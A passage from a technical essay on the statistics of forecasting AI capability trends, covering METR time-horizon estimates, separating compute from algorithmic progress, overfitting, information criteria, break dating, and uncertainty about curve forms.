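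Suppose the compute of the best systems grows steadily, so that log F rises by r each year. Their ability then rises by kr + g a year, and data on those systems determine only this sum. If ability rises by 0.55 units a year and compute grows fivefold, r is about 1.61, and k values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all fit the data equally well. But the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 49 a year if k is 0.1, 3.1 if k is 0.2, and 1.25 if k is 0.3.

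Real systems do not lie exactly on one line, so k and g can be separated in principle, but only imprecisely. A correlation of ρ between log compute and date multiplies their standard errors by 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 3.2 at ρ = 0.95.

Ho and colleagues estimate k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data and differ only in compute. This is a sensible way around the problem, but they had enough data for only three families of four models each. They then hold k fixed and estimate g from the best systems over time.

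| Source of k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× (1 to 50) |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) |

The central estimate is sixfold, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. The range is wide because k is in the denominator of an exponent, so modest differences in k between model families produce very large differences in e^(g/k). The arbitrary unit of ability doesn't contribute to the range, because stretching the scale multiplies g and k by the same factor and leaves e^(g/k) unchanged. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it.

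The last row uses many more models but has a known bias. Later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression that omits the date attributes both effects to compute. This makes the estimate of k too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. A regression that includes both compute and date gives 20× a year, with an interval of 7 to 40, but it relies on the same weak separation as before.

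Ho and colleagues also looked for later systems that matched an earlier one with less compute. The estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, depending on the level of ability. This method is especially unreliable when the two systems were released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 5^12-fold, or 244-million-fold, reduction per year. All of these estimates assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the data are too sparse to test.

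### A few long tasks set the horizon

METR's logistic curve for a single system avoids some of these problems, since it replaces estimated difficulty with human working time. It still needs tasks that the system sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Suppose the tasks are independent and give each one the weight p(1 − p), where p is the system's predicted chance of success. If W is the sum of the weights, and x̄ and s² are the weighted mean and variance of log task length, the standard error of the horizon is approximately

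SE(log h) = (1/(β√W)) × √(1 + (log h − x̄)²/s²)

A task with a 98% chance of success has about a thirteenth of the weight of one at 50%, so hundreds of short tasks add little information about a strong system. The second factor accounts for extrapolation. It equals 1 if the horizon is in the middle of the informative tasks and 2.2 if the horizon is two standard deviations above the middle.

By the same algebra, with β = 0.9, W = 10 and a horizon two standard deviations above the mean, changing one failed task of average length to a success raises the horizon by about 12%. The same change to a failed task as long as the horizon raises it by about 74%.

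The effect appears in METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's method, points out that the model passed roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed all the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. There seem to have been only six such tasks, most of them hacking contests, and the critique suggests that Anthropic avoided training on that skill for safety reasons. METR's suite at the time had 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which most of the year's progress occurred.

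The exponential trend does not seem to be an artifact of the logistic curve, although the critique suggests that the curve almost guarantees it. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with another shape and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated each success rate only from tasks of similar length and found much the same trend, but with wider intervals. The logistic curve makes the horizon look more precise because it also uses tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon to locate the 50% point, so the added precision is only as reliable as the assumed shape.

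METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11. If β is 0.9, just 13 independent tasks of exactly the right length would give an interval about that wide, although the suite had well over a hundred tasks. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of its main developers wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026).

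By May 2026 the best systems had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, notes that this early version was considerably less capable than the one launched on 7 April, so its measurement is also a poor guide to the product that customers received.

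### The dispute over 80% horizons

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, as METR's repeated runs with GPT-5 showed. An "80% horizon" can therefore mean either the task length at which the system passes a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it passes 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 2. Half of the tasks of any length are as hard as typical tasks ten times longer, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks ten times shorter. The system passes 80% of 30-minute tasks of typical difficulty. On random 30-minute tasks, it passes nearly all the easy ones but almost none of the hard ones, which are as hard as typical five-hour tasks. Its average success rate on random tasks reaches 80% only when they are about 5 minutes long, where it passes 60% of the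 hard ones. The 50% horizon is 60 minutes under both definitions, because the easy and hard tasks balance.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimated both quantities with a Bayesian version of the ability model, in which each task's difficulty is

difficulty = a + b log t + ε

and ε is the task's own departure from what its length predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes on a typical task and 0.8 minutes on a random one. METR had reported about 15 minutes. The reanalysis concluded that METR had measured success on typical tasks and overstated 80% horizons by about an order of magnitude.

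METR replied that its curve is closer to the random-task definition. It fits a single curve to the outcomes on all tasks, easy and hard, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. The reanalysis's figures for the latest system partly support this. They were about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, with METR's figure of 42 minutes in between. The reanalysis's author agreed that METR's figure wasn't a typical-task horizon, but doubted that it was a random-task horizon, since METR never explicitly averages over ε.

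Barry agreed that the random-task definition is the right one and had used it in his own Bayesian model. His 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice as long as METR's, whereas the reanalysis had found much shorter ones. His 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, though most of the differences were within the uncertainty. He had not yet published the details.

He suspects that the two models disagree because of how they treat errors in the recorded task lengths. If the recorded length differs from the true one by an error u on the log scale, the model becomes

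difficulty = a + b log(recorded length) + (ε − bu)

We can estimate only the combined scatter in brackets from the AI systems' results. The reanalysis treated all of it as real variation in difficulty, including errors in METR staff's estimates of task length. Barry separated out the tasks with measured human times and based his horizons on those alone. This avoids the errors in estimated lengths, but it leaves little data on the longest tasks, where the best systems differ, because he recalls that only about 5 of the 30 longest had measured times.

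Barry's explanation is plausible, though he offered it after only a quick look at the code. The raw success rates could also test the shortest estimate directly. If 0.8 minutes were right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would pass fewer than 80% of tasks lasting a few minutes.

The choice of definition also changes forecasts. The reanalysis puts the effect at no more than about a year, but its own results for steady exponential growth show a delay of 20 months. The 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 for random ones. That delay matches the gap between 21.1 and 0.8 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings at 4.3 months each.

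## Overfitting when there are few data points

Adding a parameter to a curve can only bring it closer to the results used in the fit. Part of the improvement may reflect a real pattern, and the rest comes from fitting noise that will be different in new results. Almost every fit overfits a little in this way, but overfitting becomes a problem when a simpler curve would have predicted new results better.

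Overfitting is different from non-identifiability. A quadratic fitted to six results has a single best fit but can still forecast very badly. Conversely, a loss law fitted at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters may predict losses at that ratio very well, even though the data don't determine its parameters.

### Six results and a straight line

Suppose an analyst has six results at times 1 to 6, each with independent noise of standard deviation s, and wants a forecast for time 12, six steps past the last result. If the truth is a straight line and the analyst fits one, the standard error of the forecast mean is

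SE = s √(1/6 + 8.5²/17.5) ≈ 2.1s

Here 8.5 is the distance from the average time, 3.5, to the forecast, and 17.5 is the sum of the squared distances from 3.5 to the six results. A quadratic adds a curvature term, (t − 3.5)² minus its average over the six results. This term equals 69.3 at time 12, and its squares at the six results add up to 37.3, so

SE = s √(1/6 + 8.5²/17.5 + 69.3²/37.3) ≈ 11.5s

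The table adds a cubic. The typical miss is the root mean square of the residuals.

| Curve | Parameters | Typical miss on the six results | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.82s | 2.1s |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.71s | 11.5s |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.58s | 72s |

Each extra parameter makes the fit look slightly better and the forecast several times less certain.

However, if the true trend is curved, the line's forecast is biased, and its standard error doesn't include the bias. On average, the quadratic forecasts better when the true curvature is larger than the standard error of a curvature estimate from six results. Curvature equal to that standard error moves the first and last results by only about half of s, too little to notice, but it moves the true value at time 12 by 11.3s. Six results therefore aren't enough to choose between the line and the quadratic, and the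 line's standard error is small because fitting a line assumes there is no curvature.

### Penalties for extra parameters

Analysts often choose between curves with a criterion that charges for every parameter. For a least-squares fit to n results with k parameters and a residual sum of squares RSS, the two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = n log(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n log(RSS/n) + k log n

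Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. AIC estimates how well the fitted curve would predict new data of the same kind, and BIC approximates how probable the model is given the data. With six results, BIC is more lenient than AIC despite its reputation for being stricter, because its penalty per parameter, log n, is below AIC's penalty of 2 when n is 7 or less. If the true relationship is linear, a quadratic still has the lower AIC in about 36% of sets of six results, and the lower BIC in about 38%. With plenty of data, the quadratic would have the lower AIC about 16% of the time.

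A correction for small samples, AICc, adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1) to AIC, where K also counts the noise variance as a parameter. With six results, this term is so large that AICc almost never picks the quadratic, even if the truth is clearly curved. Wrongly rejecting the quadratic is better than making a forecast with a standard error of 11.5s, but the rejection is little evidence against curvature.

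### When to start the trend

The formulas count only the parameters that the computer adjusts. Analysts adjust others by hand when they decide where a trend starts, whether it has a break, which systems count as the frontier and which runs to drop. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that recent work found that seemingly minor fitting choices can materially change a scaling law. A choice made after looking at the results can fit the noise just as a computer-adjusted parameter can, and no standard error accounts for it.

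METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the start date matters. It gives doubling times for three windows, measured with the original suite of 170 tasks and with an enlarged suite of 228 (95% intervals in brackets where METR gave them):

| Systems released since | Original suite, days | Enlarged suite, days |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
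| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

For the longest window, METR combined the new measurements with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not test again.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about five doublings longer. Extrapolating from this one measurement at the three rates on the enlarged suite gives a one-month horizon in July 2028, September 2027 and February 2027.

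If results are evenly spaced, starting the fit late enough to halve their number makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large. METR gave no interval for the window since 2024. Its original 2025 report had already suggested that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that this suggestion rested on only six data points. The later figure of 89 days is at the fast end of that range, so the six points turned out to be a decent guide, though nobody could have known that from those points alone.

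A trend fitted over a long window can also forecast poorly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making her software engineering forecasts, she thought they were much too conservative. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the interval is very wide, so that one measurement is weak evidence about the trend.

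More data has not closed the gap between the doubling times for the two time windows. Poleg, who charts METR's published results, reported doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, using data through April 2026. Both figures are close to those from January, so a few noisy systems probably don't explain the gap.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days with the original suite and 131 days with the enlarged one. The enlarged suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and shifts at opposite ends of a trend change its slope the most. METR notes that 131 days lies inside the original suite's interval, but adds that the interval describes a completely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs. Because of this overlap, a result inside the interval is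 weaker evidence that the trend is robust to the choice of tasks.

### Dating a break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a break date from the data. From 149 systems released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI kept the 17 that set a new record on its capabilities index. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitting two line segments that met at each date. The fit with the smallest residuals put the break at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and by 15.5 after it.

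| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two segments | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The evidence ratio between two models is the exponential of half their difference in AIC. Epoch AI reports a ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break, from a difference of 5.2. The small-sample correction reduces the difference to about 1.6 and the ratio to about 2.2. Even that ratio is a little too high, because searching over thousands of dates gives more chances to fit noise than one ordinary parameter does.

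In Epoch AI's resamples of the 17 records, the two-segment model had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time. Every resample comes from data that already show the bend, so these percentages are not probabilities that the break is real. Resampling is more useful for showing how loosely the data determine the break's date and the change in slope. On the full dataset, it gave 90% intervals of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes.

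The comparison also included only one alternative, a straight line. Epoch AI acknowledges that it didn't test smooth exponential growth, and Ho and colleagues warn that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. The results favour some speed-up over none, but provide much less evidence about whether it was sudden.

The date of the break matters because people use it to identify a cause. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch AI later divided its index at that release and found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Fits to METR's horizons also give different break dates. Epoch AI's fit puts the break in October 2024, whereas *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a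 fit with a break in February or March and concludes that reasoning models came too late to explain it.

The April fit requires its two segments to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. This could explain the five months between April and September. If the index had jumped by about 3 points in September and then grown faster, the later line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier one in April. Epoch AI found in its April 2026 report that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and faster growth. That makes an effect of reasoning models more plausible than the April date suggests, though it doesn't prove one.

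Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons both show an acceleration, but they may not be independent evidence for it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a shared measurement artefact could produce an acceleration in both, since benchmarks are partly a product of the models they test. The paper does not show that this happened, but the possibility makes the agreement weaker evidence than it would be if the two trends were known to be independent.

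### Which systems and runs to include

A trend through record-setting systems has another hidden choice in it, the definition of a record. In the same report, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways:

- systems that beat every earlier one on release
- the main numbered releases of three large developers
- the best available score on each day
- the same daily series, with straight lines drawn between records

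Its broad conclusions held in all four versions, which is a good check. The daily versions need care because they turn a few dozen releases into hundreds of values without adding information. BIC treats those values as independent, so its penalty for a break becomes far too weak.

Adding one system can change the estimates for the others. In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by fitting an ability model to scores on ten benchmarks, then relating ability to measured horizons using eight systems. Opus 4.6 had results on only four of the benchmarks and GPT-5.3-Codex on three, with one in common. A very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, put Opus 4.6 far ahead.

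Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding them to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of a coding benchmark. The refitted model placed GPT-5.3-Codex slightly above Opus 4.6, although neither system's results had changed. METR's measurements put Opus 4.6 first, so the extra data made the ranking less accurate. The forecaster had suspected that the first estimate was too high and guessed 8.7 hours, which is below METR's figure of about 12 hours but well within its interval.

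Scaling laws can have the same problem, even when the dataset looks large. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) trained 22 networks of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with varied widths and depths, and saved over 4,000 checkpoints. It used two methods to estimate the exponent for how fast the best network size grows with compute, and applied them to different subsets of the results. Its version of the envelope method uses only networks that are best at some compute budget, and the direct fit uses the loss law.

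| Results included | Exponent, envelope method | Exponent, direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints of the main runs | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| More than 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Runs with half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Runs with the learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.597 | 0.699 |

Increasing compute 100-fold makes the best network 8 times larger if the exponent is 0.458, and 40 times larger if it is 0.799. The envelope method varies more because few of the 4,000 checkpoints lie on the envelope, so the effective number of points is small. Not all of the variation comes from overfitting. With more than 120 billion tokens, every network has at least 60 tokens per parameter, which is far from the usual optimum. A loss law of slightly the wrong form would give a different exponent there.

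McLeish and colleagues also picked five of their networks that resembled five from the Chinchilla study and refitted both sets with the direct method. The exponent rose from 0.513 to 0.612 for the Chinchilla runs and fell from 0.697 to 0.632 for their own. Because the exponents moved in opposite directions, no standard correction for small samples of networks would fix both. McLeish and colleagues cite advice from Choshen and colleagues (2024) that five models are ample for a scaling law. That may be true for predicting loss, but in these two cases fitting to only five models changed the exponent by 0.06 to 0.10.

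### Curves that can bend

The curve that best fits the existing results can have the wrong exponent for larger scales. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, trained an image classifier on growing amounts of data and fitted its error rate with a power law plus a floor. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 all passed close to the results for up to 500 million training images. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion images. Cutting the error above the floor tenfold would take about 15,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24 and about 320 times as much with 0.40.

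They conclude that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it extrapolates. The principle is sound, with one complication. An analyst who picks 0.40 because it predicts the held-out results best has used those results in the fit, and needs a third set to find out how accurate the forecasts really are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues mostly avoid this by comparing whole methods across about 90 tasks instead of tuning an exponent for each one. Their own curve does best on over 70% of the image tasks:

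(y − y_∞)/(y₀ − y)^q = b x^(−c)

Here y is the error rate, y₀ is the error rate from guessing, y_∞ is the floor and x is the amount of data. Setting q to 0 gives the ordinary power law with a floor. A positive q lets the curve start flat, near the guessing rate, before it falls.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, allow much more freedom. With one break, their law is

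y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

On logarithmic axes, and apart from the floor a, this is a straight line that changes slope at d. The change in slope is c₁, and f sets how gradual it is. One break requires six parameters, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence for it. They instead judge the formula by how well it extrapolates. On the benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published, the formula gave the best forecast on 69% of 72 image tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks.

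That benchmark favors a flexible curve in two ways. Its forecasts extend to only about twice the largest scale in the fit, and such learning curves can supply many more points than a set of separately trained large models. Even so, a plain power law sometimes forecast better. For MLP-Mixer networks on Caltech101, an image test, it did so in five of six cases, once with less than half the error. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would a curve that bent the wrong way for another reason. The paper also shows individual forecasts at up to 100,000 times the largest fitted scale, but these examples are weaker evidence of typical accuracy than a scored comparison.

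Even a very flexible curve cannot predict a sharp break when it is fitted only to results from before the break. If f is 0.1 and c₁ is 1, the factor in brackets changes the prediction at half the break's scale by only about one part in 10,000, so those results contain almost no information about what comes after the break. When Caballero and colleagues modelled four-digit addition, the break came at about 415 training examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only with results from 720 examples or more, even though each point was averaged over 1,000 training runs.

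### Tests on results left out of the fit

Cross-validation estimates prediction error by leaving out some results, fitting the curve to the rest, predicting the ones left out, and repeating this with different results left out. How relevant the estimate is to a forecast depends on which results are left out. The table gives the typical error for several tests on the example of six results on a straight line. This error includes the noise in the result to be predicted.

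| Result to be predicted | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four in the middle, left out | 1.15s | 1.23s |
| The last one, left out | 1.45s | 2.37s |
| A new one at time 12 | 2.30s | 11.6s |

The line and the quadratic predict a left-out result almost equally well when it has neighbours on both sides, because the neighbours constrain both curves. Most results left out at random have such neighbours, so leaving out random results can detect a curve that wiggles between the points but hardly tests what happens beyond them. Leaving out the last result shows a clear difference between the line and the quadratic, but still greatly understates the quadratic's error six steps further on.

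*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) tests interpolation and extrapolation separately. Using models of six sizes, it leaves out each of the four middle sizes in turn and describes the good result as stability under interpolation. It also predicts results at the largest size from those at smaller sizes. This extrapolation test is the relevant test for anyone planning a bigger model, but it has only one held-out size, which a poor curve can predict by luck. It also withholds the most informative runs, so the analyst should refit the chosen curve to all the data.

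Epoch AI's April 2026 report used an expanding window to test trends over time. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, predicted all the later ones, then added one result to the fit and repeated the process. Epoch chose the error over the next six months as its main measure in advance, so it could not later pick the horizon that gave the most striking answer. To check how stable the ranking was, it dropped each observation in turn and kept any curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials.

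Three of the four measures of ability showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, and several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. A single straight line fitted the fourth measure best, but that measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

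That test involves some hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have proposed a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released. Expanding windows keep later results out of the fit, but those results still influenced which candidate curves the researchers chose. The windows also overlap and cover a single stretch of history, so a curve that handles the events of 2024 well is credited for the same success in many windows.

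### Sharing a slope between systems

Shrinkage reduces overfitting by pulling noisy estimates towards a common value. Suppose an analyst estimates a slope for each of several AI systems. If the true slopes vary between systems with a standard deviation of τ, and a system's own estimate has a standard error of SE, the best compromise is roughly

w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average slope), with w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

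When the systems differ a lot or there is plenty of data, w is close to 1 and each system keeps its own slope. When the noise is much larger than the real differences, w is close to 0 and the systems effectively share one slope.

The slopes of METR's success curves seem to be of the second kind. In March 2026, METR tested several versions of its model by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each system's results on that family. Pulling the slopes towards their average improved the predictions, and stronger pulling improved them more. Using a single slope for all systems gave the lowest error on both measures.

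An example in the same note shows how sensitive separate slopes can be to a few results. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A shared slope is much less sensitive to a few surprising failures by one system, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

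Shrinkage only helps if the common value makes sense, and in the penalty that METR corrected in March 2026 it didn't. Until then, METR's fitting code maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − (sum of β²)

where β is the slope of a system's curve. The second term works like a prior belief that β is near zero, meaning that a system is about as likely to succeed on a ten-hour task as on a one-minute task. Nobody at METR believed that, and the term made every curve too shallow.

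As with noise in the task lengths, a flatter curve lengthens the estimated horizons of strong systems, but it also shortens those of weak ones. If the penalty reduces a slope from 1 to 0.9, the estimated horizon is 25% too long for a system that passes 88% of medium-length tasks and 20% too short for one that passes only 12% of them. Overestimating the horizons of the newest systems and underestimating those of the oldest also makes the trend between them too steep. METR effectively removed the penalty by raising the factor from 10 to 100,000.

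Replacing it with a pull towards the average slope would be better supported, but the evidence for a shared slope has the same limit as other tests on held-out results. Most of the held-out families contain tasks of lengths that other families also cover, so METR's test mainly measures interpolation. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so its results can't show whether the strongest systems would keep to the shared slope on longer tasks.

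## When the form of the model is itself uncertain

Standard errors and bootstraps take the formula as given. If someone fits a straight line to a curved trend, every bootstrap sample produces another straight line, and the spread of those lines contains no information about the curvature.

Suppose an analyst has several candidate forms and gives form k the probability w_k. Under that form the forecast has mean m_k and variance V_k. If m is the weighted average of the means, the total variance of the forecast is

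Var = Σ w_k V_k + Σ w_k (m_k − m)²

A bootstrap within one form estimates only that form's V_k. An interval from a single form leaves out the second sum, which measures how far the forms disagree.

More data make every V_k smaller, but they reduce the second sum only if they show which form is right. That is hard when the new results cover the same range as the old ones. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon follows a gentle curve, and the analyst fits a line to evenly spaced results. If the gap between the curve and the line is typically 0.1 within the measured range, it grows to 2.9 at one range-length beyond the last result, an 18-fold difference in the horizon. With noise of 0.4 per result, detecting the curvature at two standard errors takes about 64 results. If the measured range were 50% longer, 13 would be enough.

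### Eleven other success curves for one system

METR warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that its time horizon estimates depend more on analysis choices as systems approach the limit of the task suite. To measure this, METR replaced its logistic success curve with eleven alternatives, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

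The standard curve has a specific weakness. It predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, and AI systems do occasionally fail those. One failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success costs as much log-likelihood as ten failures where it predicts 50%, so the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate a few odd failures. METR tried several ways around this:

- One slope for all systems.
- A ceiling of 99.5% on the success rate, with or without an allowance for repeated attempts at a task tending to succeed or fail together. The figure comes loosely from research on how often people fail at trivial tasks.
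- Curves that approach 100% more slowly or with a different shape. One is the Cauchy curve, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, and another is the Weibull survival curve, which treats failure like a death that becomes likelier as the task gets longer.
- Least squares instead of maximum likelihood, for both the logistic and the Cauchy curve. The odd failure then counts about four times as much as one at 50%, not ten times.
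- No formula at all, using four kinds of smoothing, such as the average success rate on tasks within a factor of two in length.

For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems generally varied less. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to a factor of 2. Testing the methods on left-out task families did little to narrow the choice, because local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic variants predicted almost as well as the shared-slope model.

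A factor of 1.5 is small beside the bootstrap interval for Opus 4.6, whose upper end is 13 times its lower end. METR concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Its own results allow a rough check, because it recalculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 with four of the curves, on all tasks and on private tasks only, after correcting for noise in the task lengths:

| Success curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
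|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with a ceiling | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

Within a column, the longest horizon exceeds the shortest by at most 15%. Removing the 34 public tasks from the set of 228 lowers the horizon by 23 to 30%, whichever curve is used. Without the noise correction, the horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, as described earlier. Four of the machine-learning tasks behind this drop had success rates of 0 to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 86 to 100% for Opus 4.6.

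The same calculation suggests that noise caused some of the apparent uncertainty about the curve. Before the noise correction, these four curves gave horizons from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. Much of that disagreement disappears after the correction, because noise inflates the horizon less when all systems share a slope. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, so the agreement between the corrected values is encouraging but not proof.

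All eleven alternatives still measure difficulty by human working time, which METR calls a very imperfect proxy. Trying more curves can't reveal an error in that assumption. Nguyen and Fithian recommend showing the success rate at every task length, which they consider a more complete summary of the fit than the 50% horizon alone.

### Four trends through the same results

How the horizon grows over time is much less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used one Bayesian ability model and varied only the formula for how ability rises with release date. It tried a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which lets growth accelerate; a power law, which can bend either way; and a saturating curve, which has a ceiling.

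The four forms predicted left-out results about equally well, with scores (sums of log predictive probabilities) that differed by at most about 6 points. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon were much further apart:

| Trend | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
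| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

The central dates from the linear and quadratic trends differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. The quadratic trend's central date for 125 years is 18 months before the start of the linear trend's interval. With equal weights on the three trends that keep growing, the law of total variance gives a standard deviation of about 17 months, compared with 7 months for the linear trend alone.

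According to the reanalysis, all these intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human task times as exact. The public data contain only the average time for each task, so the author could not properly estimate the error in those times. Including that error would widen the interval for each trend, but there is no reason to expect it to bring the trends closer together.

METR replied that its data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of these curves would probably fit the earlier results badly. It guessed that a straight line and a power law with slight acceleration would fit best over the whole period. The author then refitted all four forms to the full record, and the scores differed by only about 3 points. Adding the older systems also introduced a visible kink that no single smooth trend follows well.

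METR is right that a longer record normally helps to tell a line from a curve, but only if one smooth process produced the whole record. The kink is a reason to doubt that. A line with a break is an obvious fifth candidate. The author considered one but did not fit it to the full data because each fit is slow.

### Has the S-curve already turned?

*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve directly to METR's horizons:

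h = γ σ(δ₁ × (release date) + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling. METR had reported that S-curve fits put the inflection point, where growth is fastest, far in the future. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* concludes that this point has already passed. The paper also proposes a second model that separates base abilities from reasoning abilities.

The paper acknowledges that it judged the S-curve on the same results used to fit it, and describes its goal as dating the inflection point, not forecasting. The two are hard to separate for this formula. The curve reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point, so a claim that this point has passed is also a forecast that the horizon can't double again.

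That makes the claim testable. The preprint is dated 4 February 2026, when the longest horizon in METR's latest table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the curve had passed its midpoint by then, its ceiling was at most about 10 hours 40 minutes. METR soon estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The interval for that estimate starts at 5 hours, so the result counts against the ceiling but doesn't rule it out. The chart that Nguyen and Fithian reproduced, which runs to Claude Mythos in May 2026, still shows an exponential rise.

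The paper also minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits the trend to the horizon's logarithm. A 20% error on a five-hour horizon is an hour, and a 100% error on a one-minute horizon is a minute, so the first counts 3,600 times as much when squared. The paper's fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest systems. Since errors are roughly proportional to the length of the horizon, the logarithm seems the better choice.

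### One parameter and two decades

The AI Futures model forecasts when AI will automate the work of AI developers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how the model extends METR's trend to an "automated coder", a system that could replace a project's entire coding staff. The model allows for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up its own development.

One of its parameters, d, sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. If the first doubling takes one unit of progress, n doublings take

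(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

units, or simply n when d = 1.

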